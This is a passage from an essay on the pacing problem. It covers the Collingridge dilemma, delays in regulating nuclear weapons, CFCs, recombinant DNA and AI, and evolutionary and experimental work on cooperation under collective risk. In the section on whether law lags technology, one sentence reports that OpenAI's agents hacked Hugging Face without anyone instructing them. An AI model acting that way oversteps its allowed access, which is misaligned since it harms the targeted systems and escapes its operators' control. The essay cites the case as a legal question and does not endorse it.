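Ogburn explained why a society can be slow to act on a harm it knows about. The British historian of science David Collingridge argued in 1980 that a society will probably also learn of the harm too late. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. Croy (1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*.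 In 1908 engineers could easily have altered the car's design, but nobody could predict the problems with smog and leaded petrol. Now everyone knows about these problems, but too much else depends on cars for anyone to change them quickly.

Collingridge advised preferring technologies whose mistakes people can discover and correct cheaply. Croy objects that this requires the foresight that Collingridge says nobody has. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes, so nobody could have judged how much flexibility was worth paying for. Croy thinks that for most technologies, people's knowledge lies somewhere between complete ignorance and hindsight. The effects of electric cars were much easier to forecast in 1990 than those of petrol cars had been in 1908.

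In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant claims that technology is accelerating while law, if anything, is slowing down. He blames gridlocked legislatures, slow courts and the increasingly elaborate analysis that American agencies must complete before issuing a rule. If he is right, T is rising and d is falling. A village that took 30 years to adapt while capacity doubled every 5 years would be six doublings behind, a factor of 64 instead of 4. But legal scholars dispute how much rulemaking has slowed, and much of the evidence for acceleration is counts of journals, patents and transistors, which are poor guides to how often the law needs to change.

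### Where the time goes

Before a rule restrains anyone, people have to notice the harm and agree that it is real. Officials then have to draft the rule, pass it and learn to enforce it. If the harm crosses borders, other countries have to join them.

Refrigerator makers adopted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 because they were neither flammable nor toxic. Nobody had reason to look for damage in the stratosphere until 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that sunlight breaks CFCs apart there, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that nearly all the most contentious environmental issues of the past half century began this way, with the discovery of a new mechanism of harm. Collingridge's dilemma is weaker, and regulators cope better, when a new technology does harm by a known mechanism. For example, a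 new type of engine still emits gases whose effects chemists already understand.

Once scientists have identified a harm, they may take years to agree on its size. American scientific panels forecast in 1979 that ozone loss would eventually reach about 16%, and in 1984 that it would reach only 2–4%. CFC makers had an incentive to stress this uncertainty. In 1985 British researchers reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing each spring, which no model had predicted.

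*Social Control of Technological Risks* also discusses an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that when nobody knows how large a catch a fish stock can sustain, political pressure favours the optimistic estimates. Regulators can therefore set a quota on time and still set it too high. For example, a village council full of skippers would readily believe that the bay could replace 150 tonnes of fish a year rather than 100.

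Drafters have to define what a rule covers, and the technology may change while they do it. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that sorted systems mainly by use, with strict duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. A model that could write, program and give medical advice didn't fit this scheme. Legislators added separate duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations, with more urgency after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. *Social Control of Technological Risks* warns that a name such as "artificial intelligence" or "nanotechnology" covers activities with very different risks. Rules whose scope is defined by such a name may burden harmless activities and miss dangerous ones.

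Legislatures sometimes pass a law only after a disaster. Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to tighten American drug regulation was in trouble until the summer of 1962, when the public learned that the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects abroad. Congress passed the bill unanimously that October. Waiting for a disaster is a poor approach to existential risks, because there might be no legislature left to respond. Smaller accidents can serve as warnings, but only if they happen first and resemble the larger disaster.

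A law also needs clear standards for compliance and people who can check whether anyone obeys it. The AI Act depends on technical standards that show companies how to meet its duties for high-risk systems. The standards ran late, and the EU postponed the duties. Inspectors can also look in the wrong places. Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, but inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on the sites and materials Iraq declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they found a large secret weapons programme. The IAEA adopted a model agreement for stronger inspections in 1997.

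Treaties are even slower, because they bind only the states that consent. The United Nations General Assembly adopted a ban on all nuclear explosions in 1996. Thirty years later it is still not in force, because 44 named states must ratify it and several, including the United States and China, have not.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, avoids part of this problem. Its parties can tighten the limits on chemicals already on its list by a large majority vote, and the new limits bind every party without another round of ratification. In 1987 the parties agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century. In 1990 they decided to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries forward to 1996.

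AI could speed up the drafting of laws and regulations, but other stages depend on people meeting, thinking and learning. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine AI compressing a century of technological progress into a decade. People would then seem ten times slower relative to the technology, as if they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. As an example of a rigid schedule, they cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which in 2020 held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the agency must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings.

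The COVID-19 vaccine is an awkward example for MacAskill and Moorhouse because it went from design to authorization in under a year, far faster than any earlier vaccine. Their stronger point is that institutions usually learn by trial and error. Officials can shorten a notice period, but if a side effect takes five years to appear, they can't observe it sooner.

### How long the delay has been

Each row in the table starts with an early public warning about a specific danger. The dates involve some judgment, since one could often count an earlier warning or a smaller rule instead.

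| Technology | Early public warning | Early binding rule | Worldwide treaty in force | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1946, US law on atomic secrets and materials | 1970 | 1970s, IAEA inspections under the treaty |
| Car exhaust | 1952 | 1966, California's tailpipe standards | None | 1975, catalytic converters in most new American cars |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | 1976, conditions on US research grants | None for laboratory research | 1981, a researcher loses grants |
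| CFCs | 1974 | 1978, US ban on most aerosol uses | 1989 | 1996, rich countries end nearly all production |
| Generative AI | 2019 | 2023, Chinese rules on synthetic media and generative AI | None | 2026, the EU gains power to fine makers of general-purpose models |

In four of the five cases, at least one government adopted a binding rule within four years of the warning. Extending control to other countries took 15 years for CFCs and 25 for nuclear weapons. So the claim that institutions adapt more slowly than technology looks stronger for international agreements than for a single government. The sample is small, though, and leaves out technologies that nobody regulated.

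The length of the delay depends heavily on the starting date. The entry for generative AI begins in February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, which gives a delay of 4 years. If it began in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might pursue the goals people had given them in ways nobody wanted, the delay would be 63 years, though for most of that time there was hardly anything to regulate.

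#### Nuclear weapons

The United States restricted the sharing of nuclear knowledge in 1946, even with Britain, its wartime partner. It also proposed that an international body control atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty between 1965 and 1968, and it entered into force in March 1970. By 1968 five states had tested nuclear weapons. The treaty recognized them as nuclear powers and required them to negotiate towards disarmament, while its other members promised to accept inspections and not to acquire the bomb.

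The delay also changed the terms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An agreement in 1946 would have had to disarm one country, but by 1968 five countries had nuclear weapons and the negotiators could not expect them to give up their arsenals, which is what Collingridge meant by entrenchment. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

Still, the treaty probably did a lot of good. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states could have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and only nine have them today. Alliances also helped by giving countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build their own bombs, and so did the high cost of the materials. Kennedy's forecast may also have been too high.

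#### Recombinant DNA

Among cases in which scientists asked for restraint on their own work, binding rules came fastest for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Researchers published their concerns in 1973 and ended a voluntary pause at a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made its guidelines binding on the researchers it funded in June 1976. A few years later, it enforced them by taking away some grants from Martin Cline, a doctor who had tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without the required approval.

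*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains such speed by separating what people know about a risk from how well they can control it. Knowledge of this risk was very poor, because experts disagreed about whether a catastrophe was possible. The risk was still unusually easy to control, because the researchers formed a small community and depended on public money. The NIH rules did not cover companies that took no federal grants, and Congress considered bills to cover them but passed none.

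The experiments went ahead under the new precautions and nothing terrible happened, so the NIH gradually relaxed its rules. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts this as a success but concedes that going ahead may have been a lucky gamble. An experiment with a 1% chance of catastrophe would still end safely 99 times out of 100, so it is hard to judge from the outcome how safe the decision was.

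#### Ozone

CFCs had some of the same advantages. A few dozen companies made them, and the largest, DuPont, had reason to expect it could sell substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and rich members later paid poorer ones to switch. When scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned gas were rising, others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions fell again within a few years.

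The atmosphere has responded more slowly than governments did, because the most common CFCs stay in the air for roughly 50 to 100 years. A United Nations assessment in 2022 expected ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. If the damage had been irreversible, the same treaty on the same schedule would have failed. *Social Control of Technological Risks* applies this condition to its successful cases in general, noting that regulation often lags and then catches up, which is acceptable only if nature doesn't collapse in the meantime.

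### AI and the European calendar

The speed of AI progress makes this delay more serious. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected an error that had raised recent values by up to 20%. It evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and could report only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR's tasks don't give reliable measurements above that.

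Estimates of the growth rate differ. In METR's January figures, the horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, but every 89 days from 2024. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute gives a doubling time of 4.2 months, based on the tasks that systems complete 80% of the time.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, a little over 39 months later. In that time, a quantity that doubles every 7 months grows by a factor of 2^(39/7), or about 48. One that doubles every 4 months grows by a factor of about 860, and one that doubles every 89 days by about 10,000. The Commission could not fine the makers of general-purpose models until August 2026, 63 months after the proposal. Over those 63 months, a quantity that doubles every 7 months grows by a factor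 of about 510.

The 48-fold increase is the best rough estimate for the period of the negotiations, because the faster rates come mainly from data since 2024. The 860-fold increase is more relevant to a law proposed now that takes as long to pass. Halving the time to 19.5 months would reduce the growth to its square root, which is still a 29-fold increase at the 4-month rate.

None of these factors measures danger. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software work that a computer can score. A system that can do eight hours of bookkeeping is not 48 times as dangerous as one that can do ten minutes of it. Some dangerous requests would take an expert very little time, such as naming the missing step in a recipe for a poison. The harm also depends on who can use the system, what safeguards it has and how well others can defend themselves. A law can still apply as the horizon grows. For example,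 a duty to report serious accidents works equally well whether a system's horizon is a minute or a month.

A rule that relies on a technical number is more likely to become outdated. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses systemic risk, which brings stricter duties. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year. On that estimate, two years after a model is trained at the threshold, a developer could match its performance with about a ninth of the calculations, and the presumption wouldn't cover the new model. The drafters foresaw this and let the Commission change the threshold and designate capable models that fall below it. Whether this keeps the law current depends on how quickly officials use these powers.

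### The rules by October 2026

The EU AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. The Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI were due to begin the same day. Six days earlier, an amending law postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The high-risk duties will therefore first apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

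In the United States, Congress has passed no general law on advanced AI, but states have passed their own. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027, and WXXI News reported in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026) that developers must register from November 2026. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 addresses a real but far from existential harm by forbidding employers to use AI in ways that discriminate.

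The EU can fine a maker of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $1.2 billion for a company with annual revenue of $40 billion. California can fine the same company at most $1 million per violation, or 0.0025% of its revenue. A fixed fine, like the village's fine of 6 in the skippers' game, can become too small to deter anyone as the gain from breaking the rule grows. Publicity may be a larger threat to a company in California than the fine.

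The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers audits, internal controls and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps*, 2026). On 4 October, President Trump named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026).

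The United States and China agreed in late September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, with the next due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The nearest nuclear precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline did not limit weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not enter into force until seven years later.

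*Social Control of Technological Risks* lists AI among the technologies that are hard to regulate because nobody can define them clearly. Training the largest models is a partial exception. Only a few companies can afford it, and they need enormous data centres, so regulators can concentrate on a small number of sites, as they can with nuclear power. They lose that advantage once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download.

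### Whether the law really lags

The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2003) points out in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* that people who say the law can't keep up seldom explain what keeping up would mean. All conduct is already subject to law, including conduct that uses a new device. Killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly invented machine, and the existing rules of the road apply to a new model of car.

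When an old rule doesn't clearly apply, courts still have to decide the case, so the law adapts even if the legislature does nothing. In 1955 an English court had to decide when a contract accepted by telex took effect. Earlier judges had one rule for the telephone and another for the post, and a telex was instantaneous like a call but written like a letter. The court chose the telephone rule. In 1815 a judge considering a board that overhung a neighbour's garden doubted the old maxim that a landowner's property extends up to the heavens, because it would make a balloonist a trespasser on every field he crossed.

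Bennett Moses (2007) also thinks the picture of a race between law and technology is misleading, because the two do not follow the same course. *Recurring Dilemmas* distinguishes four problems that this picture treats as one. People may need a new rule, as they did when railways endangered workers and passers-by. It may be unclear how an existing rule applies, as when lawyers asked whether an embryo in a laboratory was a person or property. A rule may cover too much or too little. Or a rule may no longer be justified, as might happen with rules for allocating radio frequencies if devices could share them without interfering.

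AI raises several of these problems at once. American computer-crime law mainly punishes people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, no person had told them to, so it is unclear who, if anyone, committed a crime. A court could settle that question by interpreting existing law, but it could not limit how fast companies develop more capable systems that way, because no existing rule comes close to setting such a limit.

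Some officials can already act under general law, without waiting for a law about AI. Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that the US Federal Trade Commission, which Congress created in 1914, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies by the end of September 2026.

Whether a new technology makes a rule obsolete depends heavily on how the rule is written. In the bay example, a rule about the mesh of hand nets would have become useless when the trawlers came, but a rule allowing each crew to land 10 tonnes, by whatever method, would have needed no revision. The 10-tonne limit would still have become harder to enforce, because a rowing boat has to land on the village beach, while a trawler can sell its catch in another port. Bennett Moses gives copyright as an example of this problem, since digital copying made it much harder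 to police. She also argues that technology-neutral drafting isn't enough to keep laws working, and that agencies, courts and law reform bodies have to keep adjusting them.

Legislating early can also be a mistake, because legislatures respond slowly to continuing change (Bennett Moses, 2007, *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?*). In 1865 the British Parliament required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle, and a version of that rule survived until 1896. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals, at a time when scientists thought carcinogens were rare. Later research suggested that at least half of all chemicals might cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Courts refused to let agencies make exceptions for trivial risks, and Congress did not change the rule for pesticide residues until 1996.

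*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further and argues that the future needs protection from the law. In its account, a breakthrough brings wonder, then fear, then legislation that shields established companies and discourages experiments. It argues that the general tools of the common law would have worked better. The cancer rule fits this pattern well, but it is also an example of the pacing problem, because Congress left the rule in place for decades while scientists knew it was out of date.

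The critics' case is strongest for harms that a court can repair. Someone whose car explodes can sue the maker, and other makers learn from the judgment. Legal penalties work much less well against a catastrophe. Murder law covers a person who releases an engineered virus, but it won't deter someone who wants to die with everyone else. A company can't compensate the victims of an accident that also kills its customers, its shareholders and the judges who would hear the case. Such dangers need rules that apply before any harm occurs, when the lack of knowledge that Collingridge described is at its worst.

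That makes early mistakes more likely, and some would do harm. If the scientists at Asilomar had persuaded governments to ban recombinant DNA permanently, doctors would not have had the human insulin made in bacteria, which became available in 1982, or the hepatitis B vaccine made in yeast, which became available in 1986.

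## Whether cooperation grows with the stakes

In 1974, biologists suspended recombinant DNA research before any law required it, because they feared that a mistake might be catastrophic. If people generally cooperate more as the stakes rise, the argument that existential risk grows when technology outpaces institutions is weaker. Technology would make recklessness more dangerous, but it would also lead people to show more restraint, so slow institutions would matter less.

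### Five ways for cooperation to evolve

*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) defines a cooperator as someone who bears a cost c so that another individual receives a benefit b. A defector bears no cost and provides no benefit. If individuals meet at random, defectors always do better and cooperators die out. Nowak describes five mechanisms that can reverse this.

| Mechanism | How cooperators succeed | Condition |
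|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | They help relatives, who tend to carry the same genes | r > c/b, where r is the relatedness of helper and helped |
| Direct reciprocity | The same two individuals meet again and can repay each other | w > c/b, where w is the chance of another meeting |
| Indirect reciprocity | Helpers gain a good name, and others help them | q > c/b, where q is the chance of knowing someone's reputation |
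| Network reciprocity | Cooperators cluster together and help one another | b/c > k, where k is the average number of neighbours |
| Group selection | Groups of cooperators grow faster and replace other groups | b/c > 1 + n/m, for m groups of at most n members |

Every mechanism works only if b/c is high enough. This favours the scaling claim, because when a reckless act does more harm, refraining from it does others more good, so b rises. Suppose restraint costs a skipper 1 and saves a neighbour 2. Direct reciprocity can then sustain restraint only if the two have a better than 50% chance of dealing with each other again. If trawlers raise the saving to 10, any chance above 10% is enough. But trawlers may also raise the cost of restraint, as the intensification claim predicts. If that cost rises to 6, the chance must be above 60%. Cooperation therefore becomes easier only if the benefit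 of restraint grows proportionally faster than its cost.

Rönn doubts that the first, second and fourth mechanisms in the table can work for humanity as a whole, because they depend on family ties, individual exchanges and small groups. He probably dismisses direct reciprocity too quickly, because for most of the Cold War the worst danger came from two superpowers that dealt with each other constantly and expected to keep doing so.

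Direct reciprocity, by contrast, can break down after a mistake. Under the strategy called tit-for-tat, a player cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move, so a single accidental defection can start a long series of retaliations. Nowak explains that a more generous version copes better with mistakes because it overlooks a defection with probability 1 − c/b, where c is the cost of cooperating and b is the benefit to the other player. With a benefit of 10 and a cost of 1, a generous player forgives 90% of the time. This strategy still depends on the players surviving the defection.

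### From genes to societies

Independent units have repeatedly merged into larger ones in the history of life. Genes joined into genomes, single cells into bodies, and some animals into societies. Each of these major transitions had to overcome selection for parts that benefit at the expense of the whole. For example, short strands of RNA copy themselves faster than long ones. Rönn describes strands of as few as 218 units that outcompete longer ones, though they are too short to carry useful genes. He suggests that early life overcame this problem when membranes enclosed groups of RNA molecules, which could then help build and stabilize the membrane that protected them. Honeybee workers police one another by eating most of the eggs that other workers lay.

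The body's defences against cancer are an example of such policing. A human has roughly 30 trillion cells, and selection among them favours a mutant that divides faster than its neighbours, because it leaves more descendants. But healthy cells normally stop dividing when they become crowded. A protein called p53 can stop a damaged cell from dividing or make it destroy itself, and the immune system kills some of the abnormal cells that remain. A tumour usually needs several mutations to get past these defences, and acquiring them can take decades. The defences evolved because selection also acts on whole bodies, and an animal that dies young of cancer leaves few offspring.

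Cancer defence in large animals is the best biological example of policing that grew with the danger. Large animals need better defences because they have more cells that could become cancerous. Elephants appear to die of cancer less often than humans do, even though they have dozens of times as many cells. This may be partly because elephants have about 20 copies of the gene for p53, many of them incomplete, while humans have one.

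Stronger defences against cancer required selection in elephants. Those with weaker defences died, and those with stronger ones replaced them. But selection does not make such defences perfect. Cancer still causes about one in six human deaths, mostly after the age at which people have children, when selection against it is weak.

### Selection within and between groups

In multilevel selection, individuals compete within groups while the groups compete with one another. The Price equation can separate the two if villages take the place of individuals, because the change within a village is itself the result of selection among its members. When successors copy faithfully, this gives

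(average w) × (change in average z) = Cov(W, Z) + E(Cov(w, z))

where W and Z are the averages of w and z in each village. The first term on the right measures selection between villages. The other is the average effect of selection within them, weighted by village size.

Take two villages of 100 skippers each, and let z be 1 for a restrained skipper and 0 for a reckless one.

| | Village A | Village B |
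|---|---|---|
| Restrained skippers | 80, with 2 successors each | 20, with 1 successor each |
| Reckless skippers | 20, with 2.5 successors each | 80, with 1.5 successors each |
| Restrained share in the next generation | 160 of 210 (76%) | 20 of 140 (14%) |

The share of restrained skippers falls within each village, but their share of the total rises from 50% to 51.4% because village A grows faster. The between-village term is 0.105 and the within-village term is −0.08. Their sum, 0.025, equals the average number of successors, 1.75, times the increase in the restrained skippers' share of the total, 0.0143.

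If the villages merge before they reproduce, everyone fishes the same water, and a restrained skipper leaves 1.5 successors while a reckless one leaves 2. The total number of successors is unchanged, but the between-village term disappears, and the restrained share falls from 50% to 43%.

Merging has a similar effect in Nowak's rule for group selection. Among 800 individuals, cooperation needs a benefit more than 3 times its cost if they live in 20 groups of 40, but more than 51 times its cost if they live in four groups of 200. For cooperation to last, cooperative groups also have to keep splitting and replacing others. If villages A and B merely kept growing, reckless skippers would eventually take over both.

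### A species without a rival

Human groups compete with one another, but humanity as a whole has no rival to replace it if it fails. Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024), in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*, argue that this competition has long favoured larger groups that exploit their surroundings more intensively. A group that finds a better way to extract resources grows and spreads, and its larger population then needs more of them. The largest human societies have grown from local camps to continental states in this way.

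Their account also gives an evolutionary reason for the pacing problem. Whaling ships came before treaties that limited whaling, and a continent can't have common air-quality laws until a society spans it. Rules for managing a resource therefore tend to follow the growth that made them necessary. In models, selection between groups can produce sustainable use when each group controls its own territory. But Waring and colleagues estimate that humanity lacks the population structure to evolve the global rules that a shared atmosphere would need. They expect selection between groups to work against such rules because it still rewards groups that take more.

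*Evolution of the polycrisis* (Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that global cooperation is likely to be less stable than cooperation within smaller groups, because selection between groups requires an outside group and there is none at the global level. It lists 14 "Anthropocene traps", including international division and arms races that produce weapons capable of ending civilization. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues judge that 12 of the 14 could be in an advanced phase, and that 45% of the interactions between pairs of traps make matters worse and 3% help. These ratings are mostly informed opinion from workshops and a literature review by researchers in one field, and they call them a first step. The argument about the missing outside group doesn't depend on the ratings.

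The one-planet problem means that global restraint can't evolve as elephants' defences did. It is a weaker objection to the hope that people will see a danger coming and agree to avoid it. Countries agreed to phase out CFCs, for example, without any competition between planets. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* argues that cultural evolution includes deliberate decisions as well as blind processes, and calls for deliberate institutional reform to control the damage. People would still have to make sacrifices for those reforms, and researchers can test whether they do so when enough is at stake.

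### Paying to avoid a disaster

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put players in groups of six and gave each €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the game.

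If a group splits the target equally, each player pays €20 of their €40 and keeps the other €20 for certain. If nobody pays, each player keeps the full €40 with probability 1 − p, where p is the chance of the loss. The average payoff is then €40(1 − p), which equals €20 when p is 50%.

| Chance of the loss | Kept if all pay €20 | Average kept if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
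| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

More groups succeeded when the risk was higher, as the optimistic view predicts. But the failures at 10% are little evidence of selfishness, because those groups were right not to reach the target. At 50%, paying removed the risk but brought no gain on average. Only the 90% risk gave players a strong common interest in paying, and half of those groups still failed. They failed narrowly, which was the worst way to fail, since they had paid nearly the full amount and would probably lose the rest of their money too.

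High risk changes what is in a player's interest. At a 90% risk, if the other five have paid €100 between them, the last player does better to pay €20 and keep €20 than to pay nothing and keep €4 on average. If the other five have paid only €70, even the last player's whole €40 won't reach the target, so paying is pointless. "Everyone pays" and "nobody pays" are therefore both Nash equilibria. Players are no longer always tempted to cheat, but they have to trust that the others will pay.

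Later experiments suggest that cooperation in this game depends on more than the size of the risk. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) repeated the 90% version and added groups whose members started with different amounts, from €20 to €60. Poorer players contributed a larger share of their money than richer ones. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (2023) also found that the poor contributed disproportionately. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), groups did better when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. The messages didn't change the behavior of committed free riders, but they helped willing players keep contributing after the group had fallen behind.

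*Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* (2024) reanalysed two experiments in Spain that ran for 28 days, with one round a day. Each player received 100 points a day, and a group of six had to spend 300 to avert a possible loss. Szekely and colleagues, who ran the earlier experiment, found that higher risk produced stronger norms of cooperation, which also eroded less when the risk later changed. This is some of the best evidence that higher stakes can make people more willing to cooperate, as well as making cooperation more worthwhile. But the players risked only small sums, and they could learn from losses in earlier rounds.

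### When people copy contributors

In *Risk of collective failure provides an escape*, Santos and Pacheco (2011) model people who copy whoever is doing well. In one version of the model, players form random groups of six, and contributing costs 10% of a player's money. If fewer than three members contribute, everyone in the group loses everything with probability r.

A contribution makes the difference only when exactly two of the other five members contribute. If a share x of the population contributes, the chance of that is 10x²(1 − x)³. Contributing therefore pays better than free-riding when

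r × 10x²(1 − x)³ > 0.1

The chance that one contribution decides the outcome is never more than about 35%, so contributing can't be worthwhile unless r is above 29%. The table gives the solutions for three levels of risk.

| Risk if the group fails | Contributors needed before contributing spreads | Share at which contributing settles |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | It dies out from any starting point | None |
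| 50% | 20% | 63% |
| 100% | 12% | 74% |

Higher risk makes cooperation easier to start and more common once it has started, but larger groups make it harder. In groups of 48 that need 24 contributors, one person is much less likely to make the difference, so r has to exceed about 86% before a 10% contribution is worth making. If 200 states faced the same choice and 100 had to act, one state's chance of making the difference would never reach 6%, so the contribution wouldn't be worth making even if disaster were otherwise certain. A treaty can help by taking effect only after enough states have joined, since no state then contributes to a failed effort. But a few states can keep such a treaty from taking effect, as they have with the ban on nuclear tests.

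Santos and Pacheco conclude that several agreements among small groups may work better than one global summit. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom had argued for a similar "polycentric" approach, and *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* (2022) found support for it in a version of Milinski and colleagues' game.

In the model, however, people escape free-riding only when there are many groups. Some groups lose everything while others don't, so people can copy members of the successful ones. If the whole population is a single group, a disaster hits contributors and free riders alike, so imitation favours free-riding at every level of risk, just as it favoured overfishing in the bay. Small agreements can therefore protect lakes and forests whose destruction hurts mainly the people nearby. When everyone shares a danger, people have to work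 out in advance that contributing is worthwhile.

### When nobody knows where the limit is

Players in Milinski and colleagues' game knew exactly how much they had to pay. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know this amount. The 400 participants played in groups of ten, and each could buy up to 20 chips, the first ten for 10 cents each and the rest for €1 each. Every chip paid each member of the group 5 cents. Unless the group bought enough chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, players announced a target for the group and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

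When players knew that their group needed 150 chips to avoid a loss, eight of ten groups avoided it. All ten did when the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20. But no group did when the required number of chips could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Another version made both the loss and the required number uncertain. Across the two versions in which the required number was uncertain, 16 of 20 groups bought too few chips to have any chance of success, and the other four had at most a 20% chance and lost.

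Uncertainty about the target changes how much a player gains by buying more chips. If the target is known to be 150 and the other nine players buy 15 chips each, the tenth has to spend €6 to save €15. If the target could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip beyond the hundredth lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, who also gets the 5 cents that every chip pays, but the chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten players together. Like the skippers, the players would all be better off if everyone cooperated, in this case by buying the full 20 chips, but no self-interested player would buy the ones that cost €1.

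Uncertainty about the target also made pledges much less reliable. Among players who knew the target, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When the target was uncertain, 82% bought fewer than they had pledged, although their groups had on average proposed more ambitious goals.

A little uncertainty about the target does less harm. If the target can lie anywhere in a range of R chips, a €1 chip is worth 15/R + 0.05 euros to its buyer, so it pays for itself when R is below about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested ranges on both sides of that value in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. With a range of 10, four of ten groups made certain they would avoid the loss, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. With a range of 20, no group avoided the loss.

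Raising the stakes should help here too. If the loss were €150, players could in theory cooperate even if the range were as wide as 158 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg changed only the range, so their results don't show whether people would respond to a larger loss as the theory predicts. For some of the largest dangers, the range may be very wide. Nobody knows, for instance, how capable an AI system would have to be before people were likely to lose control of it.

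When the natural consequences of failing to cooperate are uncertain, governments can create a penalty that is certain. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with countries that didn't join. If losing trade costs a country more than it saves by free-riding, the country will want to join as long as it expects others to, even if nobody knows how much damage the ozone layer can take.

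### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence is the main historical example of higher stakes producing restraint. It resembles the games in which people cooperated because there are few players, everyone can tell whether a nuclear weapon has been used, and the punishment falls on the state that attacks.

Suppose an attacker gains G if the victim can't retaliate and loses L if it can, which happens with probability p. An attack pays on average only if (1 − p)G is greater than pL, or

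p < G/(G + L)

If G is 10 and L is 100, a 10% chance of retaliation is enough to deter the attack. If L is 1,000, 1% is enough. More destructive weapons can therefore make a calculating state more cautious even when retaliation is doubtful. Harm that everyone shares can also deter an attacker who expects to suffer from it. Rönn cites a 2022 projection that a large war between the United States and Russia could kill 5 billion people, partly by disrupting the world's food supply.

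No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but scholars disagree about why. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that leaders avoid major war because nuclear weapons make it obvious how destructive it would be, and that the gradual spread of these weapons could make the world safer. Scott Sagan answered that the military organizations that handle the weapons have accidents and pursue their own interests. John Mueller thought that memories of the Second World War would have kept the great powers at peace even without nuclear weapons.

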